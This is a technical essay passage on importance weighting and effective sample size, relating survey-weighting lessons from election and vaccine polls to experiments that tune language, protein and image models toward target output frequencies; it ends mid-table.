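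The link to KL divergence takes two steps. Averaging $w^2$ over the base distribution gives the same result as averaging $w$ over the target distribution, because one factor of $w$ converts the first average into the second. And the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

$$\ln \rho = \ln \mathbb{E}_{p}[w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[\ln w] = D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

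and in a large batch the effective size is at most about $N e^{-D}$. Each additional unit of KL divergence reduces this ceiling by a factor of 2.7. For the lawyers, the divergence is 0.26 and the ceiling 77%, compared with the actual 59%.

The ceiling is exact when a developer filters texts, keeping only those with some feature that has probability $P$. Then $\rho$ and $e^D$ both equal $1/P$, and the effective size is the number of texts kept. In other cases the ceiling can be far too high. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example where the divergence is finite but $\rho$ is infinite.

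### How the loss grows with the number of targets

Suppose a feature appears in 50% of a model's texts and the target is 80%. The average squared weight is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.2^2}{0.5} = 1.36$$

If $k$ such features occur independently, a text's weight is the product of $k$ weights, and the average squared weight is $1.36^k$.

| Number of targets | Variance multiplied by | Effective size of 10,000 texts | $e^D$ |
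|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7,353 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2,149 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 22 | 462 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 469 | 21 | 47 |
| 30 | about 10,000 | 1 | 325 |

With 30 targets, a typical text under the target distribution has 24 of the features. In the base model, only one text in 1,400 has 24 or more, and each of those texts gets a weight of at least 325.

The last column matters because Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that variance exaggerates how many samples are needed. They prove that when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, a sample of roughly $e^D$ is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. Extremely rare texts with enormous weights inflate the variance, although most batches contain none of them. For 30 targets, $e^D$ suggests a few hundred texts, while the variance suggests 10,000. But the logarithm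 of the weight typically varies by about 3 here, so the lower figure is uncertain by a factor of about 20 in either direction.

A batch that is missing the rare texts can also have a misleadingly high effective size. About half of all batches of 1,000 texts would have no text with 24 or more of the 30 features, and an effective size computed from such a batch leaves out the texts that should have carried most of the weight. For much the same reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance within a sample to judge whether importance sampling has worked.

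Exponential growth also depends on three conditions. The features have to be independent. If all ten always appeared together, ten targets would increase the variance no more than one would. The shifts have to be large. Moving a feature from 50% to 55% multiplies the variance by only 1.01, so 30 such targets increase it about as much as one move from 50% to 80%. And the targets must apply to the same text. Matching a sex ratio for each of 30 professions is 30 separate problems, and each profession's batch keeps its own effective sample size.

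Raking to many attributes can come close to the worst case. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, Degli Esposti (2026) raked a fixed sample to match 15 attributes of an artificial Italian population, along with some of their combinations. The effective size fell to 1.2% of the sample. He notes that a simulated city of 400,000 people drawn from the weighted sample would repeat fewer than 1,200 distinct profiles. His alternative generates new people from the exponential-family distribution that fits the targets, so it needs no unequal weights. Song and Hong got no extreme weights for their Korean personas, but they weighted on only three variables, and the personas were already close to the official shares.

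### Weights in reinforcement learning

Developers of language models meet the same problem when they train on slightly outdated responses. To save time, one group of machines often generates responses with an older copy of the model while another updates the current one. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two copies. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length, as *VESPO* (2026) points out. For example, a factor of 1.01 per token would become 145 over 500 independent tokens. An exponential tilt avoids this particular problem because its weights depend only on the targeted features, however long the text is.

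*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tracks the effective sample size during such training. When it falls sharply, a few responses dominate each update and the model changes erratically. The common remedy is clipping, which limits extreme weights but introduces bias, as trimming does in surveys. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses the most drastic version, which sets every correction weight to 1. This removes all the variance due to unequal weights but brings back the bias they were meant to correct.

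A smoother method is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) sets the power based on the data to control the effective sample size, and it performed better than strong alternatives on mathematical reasoning when the responses were very outdated. The resulting weights are exactly right for a distribution partway between the old model and the current one. In the lawyer stories, a power of one half would raise the effective sample size from 59% to 88% of the batch, but the share of women would reach only 32%.

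### Predictions for tuning to several targets or rare ones

This work on outdated responses shows that effective sample size is a practical concern in training language models, though none of it involved population-level targets. Kish's formula allows some specific predictions about tuning the models' output frequencies.

Updates for rare behaviours are likely to be noisy. If the target is 50% and the behaviour is rare in the base model, the effective sample size is only about four times the number of examples of that behaviour in the batch. According to *PipelineRL* (2025), a small effective sample size makes the estimated direction of each update unreliable and may destabilise training.

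The coefficient of the tilt will be uncertain too. Suppose a developer computes it from 1,000 base-model texts and trains the model to match the tilt perfectly. If the behaviour starts at 18%, the final share will fall between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts. If it starts at 1%, the batch will usually contain 4 to 17 examples of it, and the final share could range from 37% to 72%. Repeating the procedure with fresh batches would show whether the results vary this much. Methods that keep measuring the share during training, such as the relax loss, can correct this error, but they also need enough examples in each batch.

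Matching many targets at once should use up the effective sample size of a fixed batch. Consistent with this, the reward loss of Smith and colleagues breaks down beyond about 30 targets. But it did worse than the relax loss even when they gave it the exact coefficients, so poor coefficient estimates can't be the only reason for its disadvantage.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by moving in stages and generating new texts after each one. If 30 independent features move from 50% to 80% in ten equal steps in the tilt coefficients, the effective sample size at each step is at least about 87% of the batch, whereas a single step would leave almost nothing. This assumes that training reaches each intermediate distribution accurately, and that correcting one target doesn't disrupt another through shared parameters.

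Finally, a few examples can end up representing a whole group, as one heavily weighted respondent did in a 2016 election poll. Suppose 20% of a base model's stories about women lawyers mention children. In a batch with 180 such stories, the share will almost always be between 14% and 26%. In a batch with ten, there is a 12% chance that at least four mention children. If those ten were then weighted up to half the total, the model would learn to mention children in stories about women lawyers at least twice as often as before. The share of women would be on target, and the weights would not reveal the distortion. Detecting it requires comparing untargeted features of the stories about women before and after tuning.

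## What polls and validation studies show about weighting

Pollsters rarely find out whether their weights worked, because they run surveys to learn things nobody knows yet. They can check their estimates against the results after an election, and for some other questions against an official count or a high-quality government survey. These cases show how much weighting corrects in practice and where it fails.

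### The 2016 Daybreak poll

The heavily weighted respondent of 2016 took part in the Daybreak poll, which the University of Southern California (USC) ran with the Los Angeles Times. It was the only major survey that consistently showed Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton. USC recruited more than 3,000 people to a panel, questioned about 400 of them each day, and published a weighted average of the last seven days, according to Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*. Panelists gave the percentage chance that they would vote and that they would choose each candidate. Members of the same team had run a similar poll in 2012, which was also an outlier and came closest to the result, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *The Woes of Collecting Public Opinion*.

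In October 2016, Nate Cohn reported in the New York Times that one poll panelist, a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Trump, sometimes counted for 30 times as much as the average respondent ("How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages"). Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, quotes Cohn's finding that this man alone had lifted Trump's support among black voters in the poll into double digits.

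Seven days at 400 people a day make 2,800 responses, so a weight of 30 gave him 1.1% of the national total. If he was certain to vote for Trump, leaving him out would lower Trump's share by about 0.6 points and raise Clinton's by about 0.5, a change of roughly one point in the margin. The pollsters found a similar effect, often less than a point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016). He also didn't respond every week, so the published trend could move when nobody had changed their mind.

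Several decisions produced that weight. The pollsters balanced the sample on small groups such as young minority voters as well as on large ones, and few young black men had joined the panel. They also balanced it on how people had voted in 2012, with 48% of the weighted sample reserved for people who had not voted. He had been too young to vote that year, so this step probably raised his weight further. And they chose not to trim. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, argued that trimming would have left young people and African Americans underrepresented, and that the untrimmed estimate was noisier but unbiased. Gelman replied that weighted estimates aren't unbiased either. He recommended multilevel regression and post-stratification, which would have drawn on similar respondents and given one man less influence. (The panel also had a young black man with a large weight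 who supported Clinton, and he pushed the estimate the other way whenever he took part.)

Weighting by reported 2012 vote caused a separate problem, because some people say they voted for the winner when they didn't. Suppose a sample is representative, with 52% Obama voters and 48% Romney voters, but one Romney voter in 20 says "Obama". The sample then appears to have 54.4% Obama voters. Weighting that figure down to 52% reduces the share of real Obama voters to 49.7%, which makes a representative sample too Republican. When the Los Angeles Times removed the 2012 weight, the results generally shifted by one to two points, and in three of the poll's first 14 weeks the lead passed from Trump to Clinton.

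The final forecast had Trump winning the popular vote by 47% to 44%. He lost it by 48% to 46%, an error of about five points in the margin, and the 19-year-old can account for only a fifth of that. The USC team later traced most of the error to having too many rural people in its panel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017). The team had drawn its sample evenly across ZIP codes, although rural ZIP codes have fewer residents. Weighting by age, sex and ethnicity couldn't correct this, because in 2016 rural white women voted differently from urban white women of the same age. When the team weighted on urban and rural residence, Clinton came out narrowly ahead.

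The economist Ernie Tedeschi found a different correction that also put Clinton ahead by about the right amount. He dropped the 2012 weight and made some smaller changes, but did not correct the rural imbalance. Jill Darling, the poll's survey director, said that applying both corrections would have overshot in Clinton's favour. Tedeschi conceded that he might have reached the right answer by accident. More than one set of weights will reproduce a known result, so a correction found afterwards is weak evidence of what went wrong.

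### Variables against methods

A better test is to fix the methods in advance and apply them to many questions. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) did this for Pew Research Center in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* In June and July 2016, they collected more than 30,000 interviews from three companies' opt-in panels, whose members had signed up online. The questionnaire included 24 questions that high-quality federal surveys also cover, such as whether people smoke, own their home or voted in 2014. Mercer and colleagues drew repeated samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and compared the weighted answers with the federal benchmarks.

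They tried two sets of variables. The basic set had age, sex, education, race and Hispanic ethnicity, and region. The larger set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians. They combined each set with seven methods, which used raking, matching and propensity weighting alone or together. Matching finds the closest respondent for each person in a representative reference sample of 1,500 and discards the remaining respondents. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the opt-in sample and gives more weight to those who are less likely to be in it.

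Before weighting, the answers missed the benchmarks by 8.4 percentage points on average. The table gives the average after weighting.

| Method and sample size | Demographic variables | Demographic and political variables |
|---|---|---|
| Raking, 2,000 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Raking, 8,000 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Matching, 2,000 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Matching, 8,000 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Propensity weighting, 2,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
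| Propensity weighting, 8,000 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Adding four political variables to raking removed 1.4 points of bias. Replacing raking with a more elaborate method, or a combination of methods, never removed more than 0.3 points. Even the best combination left about 70% of the original bias. Quadrupling the sample narrowed raking's average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but did not otherwise improve its estimates, which were still 6.3 points off.

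The improvement was largest for questions closely related to the new variables. The average bias on political engagement was 22.3 points unweighted, 19.4 after the best demographic weighting and 10.6 with the political variables. The samples had far too many registered voters, so correcting their share also corrected much of the excess of people who said they had voted. Estimated turnout in 2014 was still 17 points too high, perhaps partly because some people say they voted when they didn't, which weighting can't correct.

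Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The panels had too many people with postgraduate degrees and too many with low incomes, an unusual combination. Suppose half of a sample has a degree, compared with a third of the population, and 40% of the sample's graduates have high incomes, compared with 15% of its non-graduates. The unweighted estimate of the share with high incomes is 27.5%. If the true figure is 30%, the error is 2.5 points. Weighting the graduates down to a third lowers the estimate to 23.3% and increases the error to 6.7 points. The two imbalances had partly cancelled out, and weighting corrected only the one in education.

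This was not limited to Pew's samples. Mercer (2017), in slides on earlier research, cites a comparison of 17 online samples in which weighting increased the error in 12. Opt-in panels are hard to weight because their members choose to join, and the benchmarks are estimates with their own errors. But these problems cannot easily explain why the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method, because every method was applied to the same interviews.

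### Education in 2016 and 2020

National polls did well in 2016. They gave Clinton an average lead of about 3 points, and she won the popular vote by 2. State polls in the upper Midwest did poorly, and a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) investigated why. Its report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues), found that one of the main reasons was that many state pollsters hadn't weighted by education. Another was that some voters decided late for Trump.

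College graduates had been overrepresented in polls for years without causing much trouble. In 2012 the most and the least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so a poll with too many of the first and too few of the second still came out about right. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education. The same imbalance in the sample now inflated her lead. Two university polls that had not weighted on education recalculated their results afterwards:

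| Poll | Clinton's lead as first calculated | With education weighting | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 11 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Michigan | 17 | 10 | −0.2 |

The director of the New Hampshire poll said that education weighting had never made a difference before and that he preferred to use as few weights as possible. Michigan's poll did most of its interviews before mid-October, which may explain part of the remaining ten points. The committee found that only 18% of pollsters weighted their final Michigan polls on education, compared with 52% for national polls.

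Evidence from other polls is more mixed. Weighting on five education categories instead of three changed the estimates in four national polls by less than 0.4 points on average, with no consistent gain. Among five opt-in online pollsters, the three that weighted on education were no more accurate than the two that did not.

Weighting can also make a good sample less accurate if the target is wrong. Surveys of all adults can take their targets from the census, but election pollsters have to guess who will vote. In a CNN poll of Florida, the unweighted sample of registered voters matched the final margin almost exactly. Weighting and the selection of likely voters then raised the share of black respondents from 10% to 14%. Black respondents favoured Clinton by 92 points, so this change alone added about four points to her lead. The published margin was three points too favourable to her.

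By 2020 most pollsters had adopted the remedy of weighting by education, but the polls became less accurate. In AAPOR's next review, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues found that 92% of the state polls with known methods had adjusted for education. The average error in the national margin was still 4.5 points, the largest in 40 years, and the polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average.

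To look for the cause, Clinton and colleagues reweighted the individual answers from several polls until they reproduced the actual result. This hardly changed the demographic make-up of the samples, but it required more Republicans and fewer Democrats. It also required a much larger 2016 margin for Trump than he had among the respondents who reported voting that year, so weighting to a reasonable figure for past vote would not have been enough either.

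One explanation is that the Republicans who answered polls differed from those who didn't. Suppose Republicans are 45% of voters and 95% of them vote for Trump, but only 91% of those who answer polls do, and the rest choose Biden. A poll with exactly the right number of Republicans would then overstate Biden's lead by 3.6 points. The within-cell assumption fails here, and weighting on party can't correct it. Clinton and colleagues consider this explanation plausible because Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, but they could not test it because nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted. They also could not rule out errors in counting new voters.

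The 2016 finding still holds, since education weighting clearly helped the New Hampshire poll. But the weighting removed an imbalance in education, and the 2020 error had another source.

### Weighting by past vote

Many pollsters next turned to weighting on past vote, as USC had done in 2016. That year, one in four national polls weighted on either past vote or party affiliation. By 2024, about three-quarters did, according to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024).

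Past vote is an attractive weighting variable because few people switch sides. In an evenly divided race where 95% of each side's previous voters stay loyal, a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of 3.2 points on the lead. Weighting that sample to the correct division of past votes reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) similarly notes that pollsters who knew who would turn out in 2024, and how those people had voted before, could have predicted the result almost perfectly.

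Pollsters don't know who will turn out, however. In the same example, misjudging the share of former Trump voters among this year's voters by two points changes the lead by 3.6 points. A pollster who uses the last election's result as the target assumes that both sides will turn out equally. If that assumption is wrong, every poll that relies on it errs in the same direction, so close agreement among these polls is weak evidence that they are right.

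CHIP50's *A few more thoughts on weighting* (2024) found that simple past-vote weights brought its survey's estimates much closer to the polling averages and reduced their spread. Those averages came from other polls, many weighted in the same way, so the comparison couldn't show whether accuracy improved. ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, an early post-election analysis, found lower errors among pollsters who used more political variables. It had to infer from the interviewing method which pollsters those were, so this evidence is only suggestive.

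False memories seem to be a smaller problem than the 2016 debate implied, at least for people who voted. Nishimura (2025) presented figures from the American National Election Studies, which asked the same people about their 2020 vote in 2020 and again in 2024. Of those who first reported voting for Biden, 95% gave the same answer four years later, as did 92% of those who first reported voting for Trump. Nonvoters were much less reliable, and a quarter later said they had voted.

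Pew Research Center began weighting its panel on past vote after studies in May 2025 found that the practice usually improves accuracy or at least does no harm. Earlier research had found that it could do harm. Pew uses official records to determine which panelists voted in 2024, because some nonvoters misremember whether they voted. It expects to keep checking whether the weighting helps, because the kinds of people who refuse surveys change over time.

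### Why a huge sample can be worth very little

In all these cases, the people who took part differed from those who didn't in some way that the weights missed. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) shows how large such a difference has to be to matter, using an identity that holds for any sample, however it was obtained.

Let $Y$ be a person's answer, and let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. In a population of $N$ people, $n$ are in the sample, so the average of $R$ is $f = n/N$. The sample mean is the population average of $RY$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population mean gives

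$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar Y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, Y)}{f} = \rho \,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma_Y$$

because a covariance is a correlation, $\rho$, times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Here $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers. The error therefore depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, and on the correlation between taking part and the answer. The number of respondents doesn't appear separately.

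Random sampling keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero. If people select themselves, nothing does. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample gives that sample's size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

Meng used a large academic survey of the 2016 election to estimate $\rho$, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump, at about −0.005. If 1% of American voters, or 2.3 million people, had responded with that correlation, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 400, which Meng describes as a loss of 99.98% of the sample.

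A correlation of 0.005 seems negligible mostly because of the scale. When only one person in a hundred takes part, even a strong pattern among participants produces a tiny correlation across the whole population. In an evenly divided electorate with that response rate, a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding means that 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters respond, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. Trump's share of the sample is then 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. With 2.3 million responses, the usual 95% margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point, so the error is nearly 40 times the margin. More responses at the same response ratio would shrink the margin but leave the 2.5-point error unchanged. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

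For a weighted survey, each person's weight replaces $R$, and nonrespondents get a weight of zero. The error is then the covariance between weight and answer, divided by the average weight. Good weights reduce that covariance. Kish's effective sample size can't show whether they have, because it uses only the weights, while the covariance also depends on nonrespondents' answers.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied this framework to American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination in the first half of 2021, a rare case where an official count was available every week. They examined one survey that reached people through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 in each round. By late May, official figures showed that 53% of adults had received a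 first dose. The Facebook survey's estimate was 70%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high.

| Survey | Responses | Error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | 9 people |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | 13 people |

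The last column follows from the formula for a random sample's variance. Bradley and colleagues likewise conclude that an estimate from 250,000 responses can be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10. Over the same months, an Axios–Ipsos panel that was recruited and run more carefully gave reliable estimates with about 1,000 responses a week.

The Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated when the true figure was 53%, so even after weighting, a vaccinated adult counted for about twice as much as an unvaccinated one. Yet across all American adults, the correlation between being vaccinated and how much a person counted in the survey was only about 0.01. The official counts had errors too, but the surveys still missed by more than 10 points when Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in those counts.

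### What this implies for models

None of these studies involved a language model, so what follows is inference. Weighting corrects a sample's composition on the variables it uses. Estimates for other variables change only as far as those variables are associated with the weighting variables in the sample, and they can move in the wrong direction, as they did for the finance questions.

The same should happen when a developer tilts a model's outputs. In the earlier lawyer example, raising the share of women also raised the share of stories that mention children. If the developer already thought too many stories mentioned children, meeting the target for women has made that problem worse, and the developer won't see this by checking only the share of women.

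Pew's comparison suggests that a developer should think more about which features to target than about how to measure closeness to the targets. This inference is weaker for training methods than for weighting methods, because all of Pew's methods could at least bring the sample near its targets, while a training method may not bring a model's outputs near theirs.

Meng's result applies to ratings that users volunteer, but not to a batch of a model's outputs, which is a random sample. If 1% of a service's users each rate one response, and users who like long answers are 10% more likely to do so than users who like short ones, then with equal numbers of each, a million ratings measure users' taste about as well as 400 ratings from randomly chosen users. Weighting those ratings by age and country would help only if age or country predicted both who likes long answers and who leaves ratings.

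In Pew's study, Mercer and colleagues judged each set of weights on questions they had not used for weighting. A developer could check a model the same way, by setting aside some features with known or agreed values, tuning the model on the others, and then measuring the ones set aside.

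## Experiments that tune a model's output frequencies

Smith and colleagues tested their relax and reward losses on simulated data, where they could work out the ideal result, and then on models that generate proteins, animal pictures and children's stories. The simulations come closest to testing the predictions from survey statistics about rare groups and long lists of targets.

### Rare classes in simulation

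The simulated model draws numbers from two well-separated clusters, which stand for two classes of output. With the classes evenly split and a target of 80% for one of them, both losses came very close. Smith and colleagues then made one class rare and asked for half its starting share, so that a class at 1% had to fall to 0.5%. Training removed 80–90% of the error for a class at 1% of outputs and about 50% for a class at 0.1%. (The error seems to be the squared gap, in which case the first class ended near 0.7% and the second near 0.085%.)

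This difficulty comes mainly from how few members of a rare class appear in each training batch, not from the loss of effective sample size that Kish's formula measures. Halving a class of 1% takes a weight of 0.5 for its members and 1.005 for everything else, which barely reduces the effective sample size. But each batch had only 100 draws. About 37% of such batches contain no member of a class at 1%, and 61% contain no member of a class at 0.5%, so a single batch gives very little information about which share the model has reached. At 0.1%, only about one batch in ten contains a member. Training still made progress because it ran for 5,000 batches, which together contained a few hundred members.

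Raising a rare class's share requires large weights. In a second simulation, the target was 80% whatever the starting share. From 0.1%, each member of the class needs a weight of 800, and by Kish's formula a batch of 100 then has an effective sample size below one. Both losses still reached the target. The formula describes a fixed batch, but each new training batch came from the model as tuned so far and so contained more of the class, which in effect moved the model toward the target in unplanned stages.

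When the class started below 0.1%, the reward loss never moved the model. Across repeated runs with the relax loss, some nearly reached the ideal distribution and others stayed at the base model, depending on how many members of the class appeared during training. A small effective sample size should make runs vary, but these results were closer to all or nothing than to a scatter around the target, because a run with too few members early on has no way to get more.

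### Thirty targets or a thousand

Smith and colleagues also moved many independent features from 50% to 80% at once. They computed the reward loss's coefficients from 100,000 base-model draws. Each 80% target multiplies the variance by 1.36, so one can calculate how much the targets should reduce the effective size of that sample.

| Targets | Effective size of 100,000 draws | Draws with at least 80% of the features |
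|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,600 | 5,500 |
| 20 | 210 | 590 |
| 30 | 10 | 72 |
| 40 | less than 1 | 9 |

The reward loss did well with fewer than 10 targets, but beyond about 30, there were usually no weights that met every target on the batch. Judging by the last column, this is probably because too few draws have enough of the features. For the weighted average to reach 80%, draws with more than 80% of the features have to offset draws with fewer. With 40 targets, only about nine draws have at least 32 features, and those few would have to carry much of the weight while giving the right average on each of the 40 features.

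So the method failed at about the limit the variance calculation predicted. This is weak evidence about language models, because the simulated features were independent by construction, which guaranteed that the variance would grow this way. Features of real text overlap, so the limit could be much higher or, if some combinations are very rare, lower.

The relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000 targets. It estimates each share from a fresh batch drawn from the current model, rather than by reweighting base-model draws. In a batch of 10,000, the standard error of a share is at most half a percentage point, however many other targets there are. But adding targets moves the model further from the base model. Even the ideal distribution has a KL divergence of 0.19 per target, or 193 for 1,000 targets, and the tuned model's excess over the ideal also grew in proportion to the number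 of targets. A third algorithm, the augmented Lagrangian method, keeps adjusting the coefficients during training. It did about as well as the relax loss but has one more setting to choose.

### Proteins and animal pictures

Genie2 and ESM3-open, two models that design proteins, rarely produce structures rich in beta strands, a common way for a protein chain to fold. Smith and colleagues set 99 targets describing the joint distribution of strands and helices in natural proteins. The relax loss cut the distance from this distribution nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open. For the reward loss, they had to reduce the 99 targets to 15 because no weights could meet the full set, and the gains were smaller.

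The proportion of designs that probably couldn't fold as intended rose in both models, reaching 14% for Genie2. Increasing the randomness in Genie2's sampling also added variety, but 74% of those designs failed, so tuning to explicit targets was clearly the better way to add variety.

TarFlow, an image model with 463 million parameters, generates pictures of six kinds of wild animal. The target was an equal share for each kind, but more than a third of the pictures were of lions. Another AI model labelled the pictures.

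| | Before | After | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 35.9% | 22.5% | 16.7% |
| Leopard | 27.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 17.5% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Tiger | 12.6% | 8.5% | 16.7% |
| Wolf | 4.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Fox | 2.6% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| None of these | 0.3% | 8.3% | 0% |

The total variation distance from equal shares, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps, fell from 0.306 to 0.101, although the shares of tigers and cheetahs moved further from equal. Cheetahs had no separate target, because the sixth share follows from the other five if every picture shows one of the six animals. But after tuning, 8.3% of pictures showed something else, such as a dog or a cat.

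An exact exponential tilt would have kept the ratio of cheetahs to off-class pictures at about 50 to 1, because neither has a target and the tilt treats them alike. In the tuned model the ratio was 1.3 to 1, so the off-class pictures come from the training rather than the target. An obvious next step would be to try a separate target of zero for "none of these".

Image quality also got worse, and some pictures blended two animals. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real photographs, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. Smith and colleagues reweighted the photographs to give each animal an equal share before scoring the tuned model, so the new mix of animals doesn't explain the rise. The reward loss avoided this damage only because it left the model almost as unbalanced as before.

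### Professions that nobody tuned

For the children's stories, Smith and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT on eight professions together, with 64 stories per profession in each batch. They had first prompted the model to use male and female characters with equal probability, which reduced the imbalance but left much of it. Tuning with the method of Khalifa and colleagues then removed about 81% of the imbalance. The reward loss removed slightly more, and the relax loss removed up to 94%.

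The relax loss moved the model further from its starting point than the other two losses did, though the average change per text was still tiny. Smith and colleagues saw no drop in quality, but their evidence is a set of sample stories. They inferred each protagonist's sex from a pronoun at the start of the second sentence or, if there was none, from a title or first name in the first sentence. A model can pass such a test by changing names and pronouns without changing the rest of the story.

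They also checked six professions that they had left out of the tuning. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

The mathematics of weighting gives no reason to expect either change. Among all models that meet the eight targets, the one closest to the base model leaves the outputs for every other prompt unchanged. Survey practice has no counterpart either. Weights apply only to the respondents in one file, so weighting a poll about housing does not change the answers in a poll about schools. Multilevel regression produces estimates for groups with no respondents, but the statistician specifies which characteristics are used to make them, and the estimates do not change the population. Tuning alters parameters that the model uses for every story, and nobody specifies how a change learned from stories about lawyers should affect a profession outside the tuning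 set.

The model may have learned a general shift towards women, which could explain the mixed result. Applying the lawyers' coefficient of 1.52 to a profession whose protagonists are already 60% women would raise that share to 87%. Such a shift would improve results for professions in which men dominate and worsen them for the others. Six professions are too few to test this, or to estimate how often transfer helps.

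### Following frequencies stated in the prompt

A developer could teach a model to produce whatever frequencies a prompt states, instead of one fixed target. Models are bad at this without such training. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, gave heads a probability of 68% when asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. Yet it could usually describe the requested distribution correctly. Larger models that hadn't been trained for this task were no better at sampling.

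Arabi and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and favours those whose reward is above the group's average. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target therefore achieves nothing, because every answer gets the same reward and none is above average. Their solution gives answer $i$, with outcome $x_i$, the reward

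$$r_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q$ is the target share and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the share among the other answers in the group. If an outcome has a target of 20% and 35% of the other answers gave it, the reward is −0.30. If the target is 30% and only 10% gave it, the reward is +0.40. On average, before GRPO subtracts the group's mean, these rewards move the model directly down the slope of the squared distance to the target.

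The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a 0.1% target is either absent from the other 63 or too common, because one appearance is already 1.6% of them. A simplified reward that recorded only "too rare" or "too common" would let such an outcome settle at about 1.1%, more than ten times its target. On distributions with a long tail of rare outcomes, the final median distance to the target was 0.60 with the simplified reward and 0.10 with the full one.

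Training helped less on distributions that were further from the training data. Error here means total variation beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Training removed 79% of this error on most of the training distributions, 67% on the same kinds of distribution with new settings, and 36% on five kinds absent from training. The table gives the results for those five, along with two tests of side effects, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows precise instructions).

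| | Remaining error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated shares | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the reward above | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training fitted the training distributions better than reinforcement learning and transferred better to new settings of familiar distributions. But it nearly halved the model's IFEval score. A developer who checked only the output frequencies could easily have preferred supervised training.

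In another experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urns of coloured balls and on national answers to opinion questions. Training removed 80–92% of the error on new prompts of both types and 61–72% on an unseen task about book preferences. When they left the answer shares out of the prompt, so that the model had to infer opinion from the respondent's country, training still removed 56–69%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points this time, more than chance would explain.

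### When the target competes with the task

Frequency targets reduce answer quality more when some categories of answer are better than others. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems correctly while also spreading its solutions over five languages. The languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French for maths, and Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript for programming. One target gave each language a fifth of the solutions. Another excluded English and Chinese in maths, and Python and C++ in programming, and gave a third to each of the remaining languages.

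Training on correctness alone destroyed the balance. The model drifted into Chinese on one set of maths problems, into Spanish on the other, and mostly back to Python for programming. Nothing in the reward favoured these languages as such. Adding a reward for matching the target kept the languages close to equal shares, at a price:

| Problems solved | Correctness only | With a frequency target |
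|---|---|---|
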